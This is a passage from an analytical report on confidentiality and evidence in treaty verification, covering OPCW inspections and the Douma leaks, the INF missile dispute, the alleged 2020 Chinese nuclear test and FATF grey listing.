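The OPCW has much experience with routine inspections, in which the government has declared the plant, often knows what the inspectors will want to see, and can usually expect a clean result. Challenge inspections would be a much harder test, because the inspectors would arrive at a site that another government had accused, perhaps a military one, and every covered machine would look like an attempt to hide something. The requesting state, a rival government, may also propose to send an observer, who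 could see confidential information and would report back to it. The policy makes the requesting state responsible for ensuring that the observer keeps that information confidential.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. There were no requests in 2024, though the secretariat trained inspectors to negotiate access and manage evidence. The managed access rules that negotiators wrote for these inspections have therefore not been tested in one. The OPCW has investigated accusations by other means, especially in Syria, and its policy has explicitly applied the confidentiality rules to fact-finding missions since 2017. The best-known leaks from the OPCW, about an alleged attack at Douma, came from that work and not from an inspection of a company's plant.

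### The failed protocol on biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, tried to give it similar rules. During the 1990s they began to negotiate a protocol that would have created one, with declarations, visits to sites and investigations. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, reproduce the confidentiality provisions as they stood early that year. The text followed the chemical treaty closely, including a Confidentiality Commission, and several of its protections were stronger:

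- Staff secrecy agreements would have had no time limit after employment ended.
- A state could have refused to let a particular employee see confidential information about it.
- The secretariat would have kept its records of who had seen confidential information for ten years.
- Staff would have needed the Director-General's approval to give interviews or publish articles about the organisation's work.
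- The organisation could not have handled any confidential data until its members had approved the whole system.

Negotiators put square brackets around text they disagree on. Only ten sets of brackets remained in the confidentiality provisions, and most of the disagreements were minor. One disagreement was over whether a state harmed by a leak could get the OPCW's own immunity waived, which would have answered part of the companies' complaint about the organisation.

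The protocol failed in 2001, when the United States rejected it. Daley mentions disputes over commercial confidentiality, export controls and defensive research on biological weapons. Since the negotiators had nearly agreed on how the secretariat would keep secrets, the remaining commercial objection was probably to what inspectors would see.

Biotechnology companies could make a stronger case on this point than chemical companies. As Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, so inspectors learn little from finding one at a plant. They would need to know more about what the plant was growing and how, which is often what the company wants to hide. The trade secret may be a microorganism the company has developed, and a thief who obtained a few cells could grow more. Model weights pose the same problem. Secrecy agreements and disciplinary hearings are of limited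 use to an owner once the cells or weights have been stolen.

Supporters of the protocol could answer that the draft let each state take the measures it considered necessary to protect confidential information, provided they accorded with the protocol. Chemical inspectors had also been handling process data and samples since 1997 under weaker rules. A company's fear of losing an organism is a good argument against letting inspectors take samples away, but a much less convincing one against declaring a plant or letting them examine its equipment and records on site.

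Some governments may also have used commercial secrecy as a convenient argument when they had other reasons to keep inspectors out. Better logs at the secretariat would not have changed the mind of a government worried about its own defensive laboratories. Negotiators could have met much of the companies' objection by requiring inspectors to test organisms at the plant and leave them there. That would have made it harder for outside laboratories to confirm a suspicious result, and it would not have settled the disputes over defensive research and export controls.

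## Poisonings and Syria: public summaries, classified reports and leaks at the OPCW

OPCW members have not used challenge inspections, but the organisation has still had to report on suspected breaches of its treaty. Britain and Germany each asked it to examine a poisoning in which they suspected Russian involvement, and its teams investigated chemical attacks in Syria. After the poisonings it published summaries of a page or two and kept the details of the chemicals in classified reports. On Syria it published much more, but leaked documents led critics to accuse it of suppressing evidence.

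### The Salisbury and Navalny summaries

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia fell gravely ill in the English city of Salisbury, as did a police officer. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team took blood from the three patients and collected samples at contaminated sites. It also obtained portions of the British samples to check the British analysis.

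In the public *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), released on 12 April, the OPCW's secretariat confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but did not name it or say who had used it. The name and structure were in a classified report for member states. Britain asked the secretariat to send member states the full text "without any redaction or amendment", according to the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting*. Russia is a member, so it could read the details withheld from the public. Readers of the summary could still guess the type of agent, because Britain had already called it a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed.

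The secretariat used the same format after a second poisoning later that year, in nearby Amesbury. In its public summary, the OPCW (2018) confirmed that the agent was the same but said it could not tell whether it came from the same batch, as many readers would otherwise have assumed. It could not tell because it did not know how the Amesbury bottle had been stored and because moisture had affected the Salisbury samples.

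Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, fell ill in Russia in August 2020 and was treated in a Berlin hospital. Germany asked the OPCW for the same kind of help, and the OPCW published its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) on 6 October.

| | Salisbury, 2018 | Navalny, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Blood from three people and samples from contaminated sites | Blood and urine from one person |
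| In the public summary | Britain had identified the chemical correctly, and it was very pure | The chemical attacked the enzyme cholinesterase and resembled listed nerve agents, but was not on the treaty's list itself |
| Only in the classified report | The chemical's name and structure | The biomarkers, or traces of the chemical, in Navalny's body |
| Request about circulation | Britain wanted all members to receive the full report | Germany wanted all members to receive the summary, and the public to see it |

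In Berlin, hospital staff took the samples while the OPCW team watched. The IAEA had faced weeks of accusations over a similar division of work at Parchin, partly because it would not describe the arrangement. The OPCW avoided such accusations by stating in its summary who took the samples and who observed.

The main reason for outsiders to believe such a short summary is that different laboratories agree. The OPCW's own laboratory splits each sample from Syria, seals the portions and sends them to outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests (OPCW, 2023). It adds control samples, some containing a known chemical and others clean, so it can detect a laboratory that reports nerve agent in every sample.

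After Salisbury, two laboratories analysed the blood and another two the environmental samples, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The Moscow Times (2020) reported that, in the Navalny case, the results from two OPCW laboratories matched those of a German military laboratory and others in France and Sweden. This makes a laboratory error very unlikely. But the chemical analysis could not show who had used the poison, and the OPCW did not claim it could.

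### Russia's replies and the treaty's list

Russia disputed both findings. It claimed that the OPCW's procedures for handling samples in the Salisbury case were too lax, according to IDSA (2018), an Indian research institute. Its foreign ministry called the German case over Navalny a "fantasy story" and suggested that the OPCW's two laboratories had ties to Western military structures, Sputnik (2020) reported. The summary did not name the laboratories, so outsiders could not assess that suggestion. Naming them might have helped outsiders do so, but it could also have exposed the laboratories' staff to pressure.

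Russia also made use of a small error about the date of the Berlin mission in one of the secretariat's reports. Zakharova (2021), in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Maria Zakharova's comment*, complained that the secretariat had not explained the error. Soon afterwards the OPCW (2021) published Germany's original request of 4 September 2020, which it had kept classified, but releasing it earlier would have left less room for suspicion.

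Between the two poisonings, OPCW members had made much of this secrecy unnecessary. In November 2019 they added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the treaty, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020). The treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but states must also declare and destroy the chemicals on this list. States need to know which chemicals these are, so the new entries made public the kind of detail that the secretariat had withheld in 2018. The article could name the Salisbury agent as A-234 and report that states now had to declare it.

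The agent that poisoned Navalny was not on the list, and the secretariat again kept the details classified. But it could now compare the agent with two published entries, which gave chemists a fair idea of its structure. Leonid Volkov, an associate of Navalny, argued in Meduza's *OPCW confirms that Navalny was poisoned with a toxin resembling Novichok* (2020) that the OPCW had confirmed both a new Novichok and an active Russian programme. It was reasonable to infer a new variant, but the OPCW had not said who made the agent or when.

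### The Douma report and the leaks

On 7 April 2018, reports emerged of a chlorine attack in Douma, a besieged, opposition-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the two buildings concerned. Any OPCW report would therefore also affect how people judged the airstrikes.

The inspectors belonged to the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which could decide whether a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it. By July, laboratories had tested 29 of the mission's 129 samples and found possible evidence of chlorine but none of sarin, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). In its final report of 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. It thought the chemical was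 probably chlorine gas, possibly from two yellow cylinders at the buildings.

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media posted an internal OPCW "Engineering Assessment" of the cylinders. Henderson, the OPCW inspector who wrote it, found a "higher probability" that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The document was very useful to Syria and Russia, which had argued that rebels staged the attack.

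Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the mission had left the assessment out because it "pointed at possible attribution" and so fell outside the mission's remit, according to SABC News. This was a weak answer, because the mission had commissioned three outside experts to study how the cylinders had caused the damage and had used their conclusions in its report. If their work was within the mission's remit, it is hard to see why a contrary assessment was not.

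WikiLeaks posted an internal email on 23 November 2019 and five more documents on 14 December. Al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* points out that four of the six concerned the interim report of July 2018. A former inspector using the name Alex had already made his claims, and his supporters repeated them as fact for weeks before anyone could read the documents.

One dissenting inspector told a meeting at the UN that, by July 2018, the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had occurred (United Nations, 2020). He said that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard, but that the matter needed to be resolved through science and engineering. Arias said that the OPCW encouraged "serious and professional" internal debate.

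### The inquiry into the leaks

The OPCW investigated the leaks as breaches of confidentiality. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) said she had led the inquiry with help from two outside investigators. The OPCW published the results in February 2020 in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), where the two former officials appear as Inspectors A and B.

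Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had helped the mission in Syria but did not belong to it. He approached companies without permission about a study of the cylinders. After the mission's leader told him to stop, he recruited university professors and gave them a USB drive that held Highly Protected material. Inspector B was a member of the mission but never left its command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for field work. He raised concerns about the interim report, then agreed to it in writing. He left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing confidential information with its staff.

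The investigators interviewed 29 people but could not determine who gave the assessment to the website. Both inspectors refused to cooperate. The OPCW promised more training for staff and a review of its confidentiality rules.

The OPCW's main reply to the two inspectors was that they had seen too little of the evidence. It said the mission did most of its analysis in the last seven months, after both had stopped working on the case. This is a reason to give their views less weight, but it does not rebut a specific claim about a hole in a roof. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an article on Antiwar.com, objected that the inquiry had ignored the substance of the leaks. The site was hardly neutral, but the objection was fair. A confidentiality inquiry led by the OPCW's second most senior official was poorly suited to settling a technical dispute about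 the OPCW's own work, and the organisation took nearly three years to publish a detailed technical reply.

### What the attribution report let outsiders check

In June 2018 OPCW members instructed the secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which can establish facts but cannot formally find noncompliance. In its first report, the team identified the types of aircraft and the air bases used in three attacks at Ltamenah in 2017, and the brigade responsible for the two that used sarin, according to al-bab (2020).

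On 27 January 2023, the OPCW publicly announced the findings of the team's report on Douma and gave the report to its Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General (OPCW, 2023), so nobody had anything to gain by leaking it first. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people.

The Fact-Finding Mission had already published photographs, the size of the holes and its experts' main conclusions. The attribution report added the cylinders' estimated mass, the speeds and heights used in almost 80,000 simulations, and the other explanations the team had considered. It also explained why chlorine gas and household bleach can leave different chemical traces, so chemists could judge whether someone might have faked the attack with bleach.

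A reader can check part of the engineering by hand. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 16 metres, the height difference from the tallest neighbouring building, gives about 18 metres per second. The team's experts calculated that the cylinder at the second building needed at least 50 metres per second to break through the concrete roof. Reaching that speed takes a fall of about 130 metres, or 140 in the team's more detailed model. Throwing the cylinder from the neighbouring building could not have produced that speed, and test drops from 16 metres also failed to break through.

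The team then answered the leaked assessment point by point. For the first building, Inspector A had assumed that the cylinder fell at least 500 metres. In his model, a cylinder falling from that height went right through the roof, but the real one had stuck in the hole, so he concluded that someone had probably put it there. The team replied that he had not justified the 500 metres, and that his result showed at most that the helicopter had flown lower.

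At the second building, Inspector A could not see how the cylinder had passed through the hole with its valve intact, or how it had reached a bed on the other side of the room. The team put the length of the cylinder and its frame at 167.5 centimetres, slightly longer than the 166-centimetre hole, but estimated that the impact had shortened them to about 150 centimetres. The team suggested that the cylinder had then turned over, hit the floor and bounced onto the bed.

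The reply about the first building is convincing, because the inspector's conclusion depended on a height he had chosen himself. The bounce is less certain. The team called it "conceivable" and a "plausible mechanical explanation" in its analysis, but stated it as fact in its summary of findings. Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that the cylinders had been destroyed, so nobody can measure them again.

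The team kept some material secret by moving redacted passages to a Highly Protected annex that all member states could read. In one paragraph, the editors twice removed a Syrian general's name but left his surname in the next sentence.

### New evidence after Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have helped the OPCW's investigators. In their fifth report, in January 2026, the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for a 2016 chlorine attack near a field hospital at Kafr Zeita that injured at least 35 people, according to Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026) said it had been a primary source for all five reports. Readers can now take that into account, but defenders of the old government also have a named source to attack.

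In March the OPCW (2026) corrected the Kafr Zeita report by adding a note to a table of cylinder markings, explaining that industrial gas cylinders have many uses. This was presumably to keep readers from blaming a manufacturer whose mark they recognised. UNMOVIC had also worried that Iraq's suppliers would be blamed unfairly, but it removed their names instead.

In May 2026, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Some resembled the munitions used at Ghouta in 2013 and at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* ("Numerous chemical weapons stocks discovered in Syria"). The finds support the team's conclusion in its first report that Syrian aircraft dropped sarin bombs at Ltamenah. They add little on Douma, where the weapon was a chlorine cylinder.

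Syria's own records may eventually reveal more. The country has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). If they include flight orders for April 2018, investigators could use them to test the Douma finding directly. Some of the documents presumably also describe how to make nerve agents, so the secretariat could not simply post the whole collection online. Of the 26 questions the OPCW has raised about Syria's declaration, 19 remain open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

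### Whether earlier publication would have helped

The OPCW had good reason to withhold witness statements about Douma. The attribution team received reliable reports that medical staff and first responders had faced threats and coercion, and it avoided approaching people if contact might endanger them. Removing names would not always have protected witnesses, because a detailed account of who was in a building or hospital ward can reveal who gave it.

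These risks did not apply to the engineering. The OPCW could have released the three expert reports from late 2018 alongside the fact-finding report, with names removed if necessary. According to the attribution team's summary, all three experts thought that the cylinder's impact had made the hole at the first building, but they disagreed about how far it had fallen. Publishing that disagreement might have been awkward, but it would also have shown that the experts had worked independently and given other engineers something to compare with the assessment that leaked two months later. The three reports were still not public in January 2023.

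Earlier publication would probably not have changed Russia's position. When the attribution team asked Russia for information in 2022, it replied that OPCW members had exceeded their powers by ordering such investigations, and supplied no evidence. But other governments and readers had to wait more than three and a half years for a detailed official answer to compare with the leaked calculations.

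## Accusations by one state: the INF missile dispute and nuclear test monitoring

The OPCW's investigators could publish their own conclusion about Douma. In the disputes over a Russian missile and a suspected Chinese nuclear test, no treaty body issued a finding. The United States made both accusations, and other governments had to decide whether to believe them. Nearly all the evidence about the missile came from American intelligence, but an international monitoring network had recorded the suspected test, so scientists in other countries could examine the same signal.

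### A missile without a name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side inspected the other until 2001, ten years after they had finished destroying the banned missiles. From then on, each relied on satellites and other intelligence. The two governments could discuss complaints in a Special Verification Commission, but it had no inspectors and could not rule on a dispute.

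American officials privately raised a suspected Russian cruise missile with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly found Russia in violation of the INF Treaty, but it did not name the missile or say when Russia had tested it. An American official first publicly used the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017.

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, gave reporters a fuller explanation on 30 November 2018. The treaty let a state use a fixed launcher on land to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft, even over a banned distance. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either set of tests could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile that could fly a banned distance.

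To prove its accusation, the United States had to show that Russia had used the same missile in both sets of tests. Publishing its evidence might have exposed intelligence sources and methods. Coats also thought Russia had expected its tests of other, legal missiles at the same site to conceal the missile. As long as Russia believed this was working, the United States had good reason not to say which missile it had identified.

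This reason became much weaker once the United States shared the details with Russia. American officials said they had given Moscow the missile's name, the companies that made it and the coordinates of tests, but they did not release the coordinates to the public. Publishing them might have helped other countries work out what American sensors could detect, but it would also have let independent analysts compare them with satellite pictures.

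### Persuading the allies

The United States began briefing its NATO allies in early 2014, but they were slow to endorse its conclusion in public. At their summit in July 2018, they said that unless Russia gave a credible answer, the "most plausible assessment" was that Russia was violating the treaty. On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers dropped that qualification and said Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated the treaty.

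NATO did not publish the intelligence, so outsiders could judge it only by how the governments that had seen it responded. Several of those governments had wanted to save the treaty and been reluctant to declare it broken, so their agreement was some evidence that the intelligence was sound. The Dutch government also told its parliament in November 2018 that it could confirm the missile's development from its own intelligence. But President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and the allies had a strong interest in blaming Russia for its collapse and avoiding a public split with Washington. Governments outside NATO had little evidence besides Coats's account and the alliance's assurances.

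Russia complained for years that the United States had not given it enough detail to identify the missile. After the Americans named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that it existed but denied that it could fly a banned distance. On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed foreign attachés and journalists a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow, and a general gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies stayed away. They had reason to be sceptical, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. Experts would have needed to examine the engine and fuel tank, and Russia did not offer access to either.

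Russia in turn accused the United States of having launchers at a missile defence site in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. On 18 August 2019, just over two weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same type. The test did not show that the Romanian site had the necessary software and equipment, but it made the denial harder for outsiders to accept. Mutual inspections might have helped with both accusations.

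The quiet phase protected American sources and gave Russia a chance to abandon the missile without a public defeat, but it failed in its main purpose of getting Russia to give the missile up. Coats said Russia had completed its flight tests by 2015 and had since fielded several battalions. Earlier publicity may not have worked better, since Russia kept the missile after the United States named it. The United States formally left the treaty on 2 August 2019. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, blamed Russian violations for the withdrawal and said that American missiles in the formerly banned range were close to deployment.

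### A network whose data governments share

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, used the same speech to accuse China of secret nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so.

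The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs most of the planned monitoring network. It has certified 307 of 337 facilities, which detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air, or sample the air for radioactive material. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where software searches for signals and analysts review the results. Member states can obtain the raw data and the centre's lists of events. Under the treaty, it is up to those states to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

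The IAEA could not share its inspectors' samples and records from North Korea in this way. The CTBTO's members can be more open because a distant seismometer records ground movement, which reveals very little about how a weapon works. But distant sensors may be unable to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing through decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. He also said China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT. He gave no time, location or size for the 2020 test and presented no evidence.

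*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, responded the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had "not altered that determination". He said the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

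On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave details that scientists could check. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or mining blast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

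Floyd's statements don't contradict each other, but they give very different impressions. A newspaper reader could easily have taken the first as clearing China, though it was probably an accurate account of what the Vienna centre had listed. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found only one event in the centre's reviewed bulletin for the wider region that day. It occurred at 10:38, more than an hour after the time Yeaw gave, and Kitov thought it too strong to be mistaken for a potential test.

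Yeaw was scathing about Floyd's first statement, saying Floyd should "reassess priorities" if his staff could not notice small tests that still taught governments something, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. This complaint was a little unfair, because Yeaw's own evidence came from a CTBTO station. But Floyd's second statement was clearly better, because he separated what the stations had recorded from what anyone could conclude. An organisation that leaves judgement to governments should not announce a "determination" about an event that may be too small for it to identify.

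### What independent seismologists could check

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found the 09:18 signal. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and tends to produce strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected if Yeaw's account is correct. But NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can produce a similar signal, especially when only one good station has recorded it, because earthquakes send out different waves in different directions. It said on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

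In an interview for *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, also stressed that the signal was weak. Seismologists had much better data on a larger event near Lop Nur in February 2022. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied signals from stations in several regions and found that they resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. That event had a magnitude of 4.8, so its waves were roughly 100 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event, since each unit of magnitude means a tenfold increase in wave size.

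The location of the 2020 event is also uncertain. The two positions Floyd gave are about 59 kilometres apart, and both are roughly 130 to 140 kilometres from the tunnels at Lop Nur, judging by the distance that Gibbons and colleagues give between the tunnels and the 2022 earthquake. American officials placed the event at the test site, but the published positions alone are not enough to establish that. The distance doesn't clear China either, because a single station has to estimate a weak signal's direction from small differences in arrival time across its sensors. At 720 kilometres, an error of ten degrees moves the estimated position by about 125 kilometres.

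Yeaw insisted that there was only one explosion, while *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, describes two. SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of the cavity. After North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, the network detected a collapse eight and a half minutes later, and American researchers distinguished it from the explosion by comparing the two kinds of wave, according to the Seismological Society of America. For Lop Nur, however, SWP states as fact that a collapse is "precisely what happened", which goes well beyond what Floyd or NORSAR concluded. The distance between the two signals' estimated locations doesn't support a collapse either, although the locations are too uncertain to rule one out.

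Kitov tried a more sensitive method on the network's data. The normal software looks for a sudden rise in energy above the background. Kitov instead compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 known events in the region, since events close together tend to produce similar signals. He didn't know the exact time of the alleged test, so he searched from 21 to 23 June. He found 30 possible events, including 12 on the 22nd. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mines and other industry. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and an analyst would still have to review his automatic results. His study shows that the official bulletin may miss many small events, so finding one on the right date is not very strong evidence of a test.

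### How large the explosion might have been

According to SWP, the State Department estimated the yield at 10 tons of TNT. Dando put it at perhaps tens of tons if the event was a nuclear test in ordinary contact with the rock. A test in a cavity, known as decoupling, could have been much larger. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, and by 70 in the best recorded case, which was in salt. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. SWP therefore multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 and gets an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons.

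SWP then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is large only if China used a cavity to hide the explosion, and the seismic signal doesn't show that it did. Without a cavity, the same signal could have come from about 10 tons of conventional explosive or from a small earthquake.

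The seismic data also cannot support DiNanno's claim that the Chinese military concealed its testing because it knew it was breaking its commitments. He would need other intelligence to establish that. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that such intelligence might exist, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did. Satellite pictures show new tunnels and other recent construction at Lop Nur, but SWP points out that similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

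American officials became slightly more cautious as they gave more detail. On 23 February Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the event was a "probable explosion", according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). That description is close to what the public evidence supports, but it is much weaker than the claim that a nuclear test took place.

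Sharing the data had a clear advantage over the secret briefings on the Russian missile. NORSAR could examine the signal without American permission and without having to judge whether American officials were honest. It could confirm that something had happened at 09:18 and also say that the evidence was weaker than Yeaw had claimed. Nobody outside the intelligence services could do the same for the 9M729 tests.

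### China's reply and the missing inspections

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. China had some reason to suspect this, because Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. But the American motive does not change what the station in Kazakhstan recorded.

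China's denial did little to explain the signal. SWP regards the lack of a convincing answer as a further reason to take the accusation seriously. That is weak evidence, since even an innocent government might not want foreigners near its nuclear test site. But China could probably release recordings from seismic stations closer to Lop Nur without revealing military secrets. These would be much more useful than another denial.

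The United States has complained about China's cooperation with monitoring before. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that the State Department said in 2020 that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. Yeaw said that China had also refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its site in Nevada. If these claims are true, a state suspected of cheating can limit the evidence even in a system designed to share it.

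In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) told the Conference on 23 February that the network "was never meant to stand alone". The treaty also provides for confidence-building measures, consultations between governments and on-site inspections, but these formally begin only when it enters into force. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to vote for an inspection. Inspectors could then look for radioactive gas or an underground cavity, under managed access rules that protect unrelated secrets. Kitov notes that gas may seep through cracks in hard rock even when a cavity has muffled the blast.

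An inspection would have been difficult in this case. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, so a single inspection could not have covered both positions that Floyd gave. Inspectors would also have had to arrive soon after the event, because the most useful radioactive gases decay within weeks or months, but the United States made its accusation more than five years later.

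Better sensors and methods could narrow the gap below 500 tonnes. Floyd said the technology to improve the network exists but would cost money. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its detection of decoupled explosions, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. The US Energy Department plans to use the data to test its scientific models and refine its detection software. If it also published the data, NORSAR and other independent seismologists could use them to re-examine the signal from June 2020.

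## Aviation audits and money-laundering lists: publication as the penalty

In banking and aviation, a bad result can hurt a country even if other governments take no action, because banks become wary of its customers and travellers avoid its airlines. By contrast, after the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, other governments still had to decide how to respond. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and publishes lists of countries that fall well short of them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments supervise aviation safety. Both normally give a government time to fix a serious problem before warning the public.

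### How FATF lists a country

The process usually begins with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries visit and assess the country's controls. It takes more than a year and ends in a public report. The experts rate the country on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern laws and institutions, and on 11 outcomes, which concern whether the system works in practice. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, any one of these results leads to a further review:

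- The country fails or only partly meets 20 or more recommendations.
- It fails or only partly meets at least three of six especially important recommendations.
- Its effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more outcomes, including at least two lows.

A country also faces review if it does not let its evaluation results be published promptly, so it cannot avoid review by suppressing a bad report.

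After a poor evaluation, a country has a one-year observation period to fix the problems before FATF can formally review and list it. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the country and requires a high-level political commitment to carry it out. The country can meet the reviewers in person to discuss their analysis before the plenary, FATF's decision-making meeting. The plenary lists and delists countries by consensus.

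The observation period is only partly private, because the evaluation report and the thresholds are both public. A bank's analyst could count the ratings and work out which countries are at risk. FATF withholds only its own warning. But banks probably pay more attention to an official list than to a long report, and the government knows roughly how long it has to avoid being listed. Russia had no such deadline when the United States privately raised concerns about its missile.

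FATF updates two lists every February, June and October. The grey list covers countries that have serious weaknesses but have committed to an action plan. The black list covers those with the most serious problems, and FATF asks governments to require extra bank checks on them or, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures. At the end of October 2026, the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF called for countermeasures against the first two, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

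Côte d'Ivoire's case shows how a country leaves the grey list. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that FATF listed the country on 25 October 2024 and decided on 19 June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were in place and likely to last, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October.

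The grey list changes often, so the table combines the list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) with later changes reported in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026), New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) and the National Law Review.

| Plenary | Added | Removed | Total afterwards |
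|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None | Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa | 20 |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October 2026 | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

### Whether banks do the enforcing

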